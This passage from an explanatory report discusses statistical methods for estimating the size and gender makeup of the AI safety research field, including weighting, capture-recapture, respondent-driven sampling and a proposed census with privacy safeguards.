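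It would be fairer to compare the 21.7% with MATS's mentors, who are established researchers. In winter 2023–24, about two of some two dozen mentors (8%) were women. That share looks much lower, but the sample is so small that its Wilson interval, roughly 2% to 24%, includes 21.7%.

The respondents to AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers fall between applicants and mentors in seniority, and the best comparison for them is the University College London survey of AI authors. Both surveys took place in 2024 and let respondents state their own gender. Counting only women and men, women were about 10% of the alignment researchers and 18% of the AI authors. The interval for AE Studio's figure extends up to 17%, just below the AI authors' 18%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But AE Studio recruited mainly through online forums, while University College London emailed published authors,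 and a difference in who responds could account for much of the gap.

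## Correcting samples and estimating who was missed

An analyst who suspects that a sample is unrepresentative, as AE Studio's may be, can try to correct it with outside information, such as a count of senior staff or a second list of names.

### Weighting

*Weighting* means counting some respondents more than others so that a sample matches known features of its population. Suppose a survey has 100 respondents, 75 of them senior, but the field is split evenly between senior and junior people. Each group's weight is its share of the field divided by its share of the sample.

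| Group | Respondents | Women | Weight | Weighted respondents | Weighted women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 75 | 6 (8%) | 0.50/0.75 = 0.67 | 50 | 4 |
| Junior | 25 | 7 (28%) | 0.50/0.25 = 2 | 50 | 14 |
| **Total** | 100 | 13 (13%) | – | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The correction raises the estimated share of women from 13% to 18% but loses some precision, because 25 people now represent half the field. By the usual formula, the weighted sample is about as precise as a sample of 75 unweighted respondents.

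The extra five points depend on the assumed even split between senior and junior workers. If 30% of the field were junior, the weighted share would be 14%, and if 70% were, it would be 22%. There is no count of senior and junior workers in AI safety. The 2025 headcount gives FTEs by organization, and training programs count newcomers. An analyst could weight by type of work instead, but the three methods that 80,000 Hours combined in 2022 gave estimates of the governance share ranging from 15% to 44%.

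Weighting also assumes that the people who answered resemble those in their group who didn't. If junior women were half as likely as junior men to respond, women would make up 44% of junior researchers by the unequal-response formula, not 28%. The field would then be 26% women, and weighting by seniority would have closed less than half of the gap.

### How Rethink Priorities tests its EA data

Rethink Priorities weights its surveys of the US public, for which official population figures exist. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* describes weighting as impossible for groups without such figures. The EA community has none, and in the *Methodology* chapter of its 2020 EA survey, Rethink Priorities saw little potential for reweighting the results to represent the whole community.

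It tested how much the results varied across the sample, comparing respondents by the link that brought them to the survey, their engagement with EA, and how long they took to respond. The link made a large difference. Men were 59% of those who came through a link shared by another person and 83% of those who had agreed in an earlier survey to be emailed.

Rethink Priorities thinks this range is too wide, because neither group could make up nearly the whole community. But a group that never saw the survey could fall outside the range.

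The chapter also sketches a correction that AI safety surveys could copy. Suppose 20% of EA Global's attendees were known to be women, but only 10% of the attendees who took the survey were women. Rethink Priorities could give those women double weight (and the men slightly less than full weight), and perhaps do the same for women from similar groups. A survey of safety researchers could ask who had attended MATS and compare the answers with the program's records, but extending the result to people who never attended a program would be a guess.

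### Estimating the unseen from two lists

*Capture–recapture* uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many people are on none of them. Ecologists developed it to count animals. In an invented field, a staff list has 600 names, a list of program alumni has 400, and 200 people are on both. Half of the alumni are on the staff list. If alumni are as likely as anyone else to be on it, it covers half the field:

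estimated total = 600 × 400 / 200 = 1,200

The two lists name 800 different people, so about 400 are on neither.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) set out the usual assumptions in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*. These are that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, that everyone has the same chance of being on a given list, and that nobody enters or leaves the field between the two lists. The analyst must also match names correctly. Missing 20 of the 200 matches, perhaps because people changed their names or spelled them differently, would raise the estimate to 1,333.

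Lists of AI safety workers are unlikely to be independent. Someone who attended a well-known program is more likely to work at a well-known organization, and people in either group are more likely to be known to whoever compiles the lists. According to *On the estimation of population size* (2017), this kind of dependence makes the method underestimate the population. The next table, also invented, shows how.

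| Group | People | On the staff list | On the alumni list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the main network | 800 | 480 | 320 | 192 |
| Outside it | 1,200 | 120 | 80 | 8 |
| **Whole field** | 2,000 | 600 | 400 | 200 |

The totals match those in the first example, so the formula again gives 1,200, but this field has 2,000 people. Most of the overlap comes from insiders, who have a good chance of being on both lists.

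Applying the formula to each row separately gives the right answers, 800 and 1,200. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) relies on this weaker assumption, that two lists are independent among people who share certain recorded traits. But the analyst would have to know who belongs to the network, and the estimate for outsiders depends on the eight who are on both lists. If twelve happened to be on both, the estimate would fall from 1,200 to 800.

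When nobody has recorded the right traits, Sun and colleagues recommend stating how strong the dependence might be and reporting a range. They measure it with an *odds ratio*, here the odds that an alumnus is on the staff list divided by the odds for everyone else. The number of people on neither list is then:

unseen = odds ratio × (staff list only × alumni list only) / both = odds ratio × 400 × 200 / 200

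An odds ratio of 1 means independence and gives 400 unseen people. The two-group example has an odds ratio of 3, which gives the correct 1,200 unseen people. An analyst who thought the ratio was between 1 and 4 would report a field of 1,200 to 2,400 people in total, before allowing for chance.

Two lists can also overlap less than they would if they were independent. A list of AI company staff and a list of university authors would share few names because most people have one main employer. If lists of 600 and 400 people shared only 50 names, the formula would give an estimate of 4,800 people, which could be far too high.

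The method can't account for people who have no chance of being on any list. If the invented field also included 1,000 researchers in China who couldn't appear on either list, the three numbers in the formula would stay the same, and so would the estimate. Counting them would require a list that could include them, such as a list of authors who publish in Chinese.

Estimates of the EA community's size show how much the choice of list matters. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, David Moss compared the survey with several other counts and found that it seemed to have reached about 40% of the EA Forum's active users and of people who regularly attended local groups. From this he estimated about 2,300 highly engaged members and 6,500 active ones. An earlier calculation had used Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income. Only 19% of them had taken the previous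 year's survey, which implied a community of 13,000. Moss thought many people who had signed the pledge took no part in the community.

Capture–recapture can also correct percentages if the analyst applies it to women and men separately. Suppose the invented staff list has 120 women and the alumni list has 80, with 30 on both. The formula gives 320 women and about 900 men, so women are 26% of the estimated field but only 21% of the 800 people listed. If the overlap had five more women and five fewer men, women's estimated share would drop to 23%.

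### Recruiting through contacts

*Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Heckathorn, 1997) introduced a way to survey groups that have no sampling frame and whose members may be in danger if identified. Researchers start with a few members, called seeds, and give each a few coupons to pass on. Anyone who brings a coupon can take the survey and then receives coupons too. Participants usually earn one reward for answering and another for each person they recruit.

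People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so the standard estimator divides each respondent's weight by their number of contacts within the group:

share of women = (sum of 1/contacts over women) / (sum of 1/contacts over everyone)

In a hypothetical sample of 100 people, 60 are inside the main AI safety network and have 30 contacts each, while 40 are outside it and have 10 contacts each. Nine of the 60 and 12 of the 40 are women, so women make up 21% of the sample. Weighting each person by one divided by their number of contacts raises the estimate to (9/30 + 12/10) / (60/30 + 40/10) = 1.5/6, or 25%.

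Jazz musicians once posed much the same problem as AI safety researchers, because US labor statistics didn't separate them from other musicians. *Changing the Beat* (Jeffri, 2003) compared a random sample of union members with a sample of musicians recruited through contacts. The union members were older, at 52 on average against 43. Women made up 15.6% of the union sample and almost 20% of the contact sample. In New York, 17% of the union sample and 33% of the contact sample were Black. A study based on the union's list, which resembles a staff list in AI safety, would have missed much of the difference between the two groups.

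The differences went in both directions. In San Francisco, women made up 22% of the union sample and 15.5% of the contact sample. In New York, they made up 26% of the contact sample, and Jeffri suspected the share was so high because women there recruited more enthusiastically.

Jeffri then combined the two sources in a form of capture–recapture. Union records and the union survey implied that the New York union had 7,360 jazz musicians, and the contact sample implied that 22.3% of the city's jazz musicians belonged to it. Dividing 7,360 by 22.3% gives an estimate of 33,003 jazz musicians in the city. This figure is only approximate, since a union share of 18% would give about 41,000. In Detroit, where ICPSR's *Study of Jazz Artists 2001* records only 59 interviews, the contact survey did not meet the study's statistical standards.

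The strictest test in this literature comes from rural Uganda. McCreesh, Copas and colleagues (2013), in *Respondent Driven Sampling*, already had data on all 2,402 male household heads in 25 villages and recruited 927 of them through contacts. The sample was representative in most respects but had too few younger and richer men, and weighting by number of contacts didn't help. Younger men were less likely to be offered a recruitment coupon. Richer men were less likely to take part when offered one, probably because the reward was worth only about a dollar. Also weighting for who accepted coupons reduced the error by 38% for wealth but only 2% for age. A survey of safety researchers could have the same problem if its reward appealed to people living on grants but not to well-paid company staff.

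Samples recruited through contacts also give much less precise estimates than simple random samples of the same size. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* describes simulations on 85 networks in which the variance was typically five to ten times that of a simple random sample. At that rate, 400 responses give only as much precision as a simple random sample of 40 to 80. If 20% of the responses came from women, the 95% interval would run from 13% to 30% at best, instead of 16% to 24%. The weights add further error because they depend on respondents' estimates of how many contacts they have. In *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics*, Avery, Macpherson and colleagues (2021) found that these reports are imprecise for people with more than 15 contacts. A researcher with 100 contacts who reports 50 gets twice the correct weight.

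Online versions of the method have had mixed success. Helms, Hamdiui and colleagues (2021), in *Applications and Recruitment Performance of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling*, reviewed 18 studies with 19 to 3,448 participants each. The fraction of participants who recruited anyone ranged from 9% to 55%, and chains tended to be shorter in studies that guaranteed no material reward. But rewards also attract cheats, and one Vietnamese study dropped 112 of its 982 entries as duplicate or fraudulent.

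### Reaching researchers outside the main network

A newer variant suits AI safety better. In *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling*, Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues (2026) asked participants to list their contacts, then chose at random whom to invite. This stops people from recruiting mainly their friends, but it works only where naming a colleague does no harm. That is true for most safety researchers, though not for someone at an intelligence agency. Many researchers' coauthors are also public, so an organizer could find some people to invite from papers without asking for names.

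Visokay and colleagues tried both versions on garment workers in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic and compared the results with a 2017 survey. With the better of two statistical methods, the random version's intervals contained the 2017 figure for five of six traits, compared with four for the standard version. The improvement is small, and the workforce may have changed since 2017. The results cover only men, because the women's network was too disconnected to use. The same could happen with a minority in AI safety whose members rarely know one another.

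Recruiting through contacts could probably reach people one or two steps outside the main network, such as a university coauthor of someone at Google DeepMind. Reaching further would depend on the seeds. If they all came from LessWrong, referrals might stay among its readers for several rounds, and Visokay and colleagues note that a sample typically takes at least six rounds to stop reflecting where it began. It would be better to choose some seeds from Chinese universities, government institutes and firms that test models. But if no ties connect these groups to the rest, the method can't soundly combine their results, because it can't estimate each group's size.

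Rethink Priorities considered respondent-driven sampling for the EA Survey but set it aside, partly because referrals might skew the sample further toward certain groups. Its *Help needed surveying non EAs* used simpler referrals for a different purpose, asking readers to pass a survey to people who had left EA or decided not to join. This method can reach people outside EA, but only those who know someone in it.

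### A feasible census

Surveying the general public wouldn't work for a field this small. Even if 1,100 safety workers all lived in the United States, a random sample of 6,000 adults there would most likely include none of them. A census would have to start from a list of names. The effort figures in the table are rough guesses that assume a list of about 4,000 people.

| Part | What it would fix | Rough demand |
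|---|---|---|
| Definition with stated tiers | Figures that differ only because the boundary does | A few weeks to agree and test the questions |
| Frame merged from organizations, programs and authors | Coverage gaps in any single list | Three to six months of one person's work, plus yearly updates |
| Shared demographic questions | Answers that nobody can compare across sources | Five minutes per respondent, and programs willing to change their forms |
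| Follow-up of nonrespondents | Unequal response | A few hundred hours, and $15,000 for 300 payments of $50 |
| Privacy rules | Exposure of individuals, and refusals from people who fear it | A trusted host for the data and a check of every published table |

The first of three tiers could cover people who spend at least half their working time on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI, and the second could cover those who spend at least a day a week on it. The third could add people who work on the safety of current systems or have recently published a safety paper, whatever their motives. The questionnaire should ask about hours, subject and motive separately, so that critics of these boundaries can draw their own. It should also identify trainees and operations staff.

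The sampling frame could start with the 999 safety papers accepted at two large conferences in 2026, which might have about 3,200 authors if they have as many distinct authors per paper as Roytburg and Miller's collection. Staff lists and program alumni would add perhaps another thousand people after duplicates are removed. Each entry should record every list the person appears on, because capture–recapture relies on the overlaps. Programs may be unable to share names, but they could send the invitations themselves and match people through scrambled email addresses. Anyone who used two addresses would appear as two people, which would inflate the estimate. The frame would also need searches and invitations in Chinese, and a way for unlisted people to register. The organizers should report self-registered people separately, since they would be an opt-in sample.

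A core set of questions would ask for gender, ethnicity (in categories that fit each country), country of residence, country of upbringing, highest completed degree, current enrollment, employer type and years of safety work. If MATS and the EA Survey used the same wording, their figures would be comparable with the census, and the census could supply the seniority count needed for weighting.

Organizers can also follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't respond. Suppose 40% of the 4,000 people respond, and 20% of those are women. The organizers pick 300 of the 2,400 nonrespondents at random and contact them with personal messages, phone calls and offers of payment. McCreesh and colleagues chose 300 unrecruited men for interviews in a similar way. If 70% of the 300 answer and 30% of those are women, the estimate for the whole list becomes 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 30%, or 26%. The people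 who still don't answer represent 18% of the list, so the worst-case bounds would be 18 percentage points apart, compared with 60 without the follow-up.

A 40% response may be optimistic. The University College London survey analyzed answers from only 4.3% of the authors it emailed. Organizations can be just as unresponsive. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* received only seven replies to a short version sent to other EA organizations. If few people are likely to answer a mass email, choosing 600 names at random and spending the whole budget on them would be better. If 420 of them answered and 20% were women, the interval for that share would be about 16% to 24%. A full census is worth the extra cost mainly for small groups, such as women in government institutes, because a sample would include only a handful of them.

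The privacy of small groups is also the hardest to protect. According to Rethink Priorities, some senior people in EA worry that their survey answers would identify them. It advises them to skip questions such as city and employer, which leaves gaps in the data on senior people. A census could instead ask for region and type of employer, and store names separately from answers. It could also hide any count below five, as MATS does.

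Readers can sometimes work out a hidden count by subtraction. If a table shows 40 women in total and 38 of them in the listed countries, the hidden entry must be two. To prevent this, organizers would have to hide a second entry or merge countries. Three tiers, 20 countries and six ethnic groups make 360 combinations, so even 1,000 respondents would average fewer than three in each. The public tables should therefore break respondents down by only one or two traits at a time, and researchers who need more detail could send their calculations to the host and receive checked totals.
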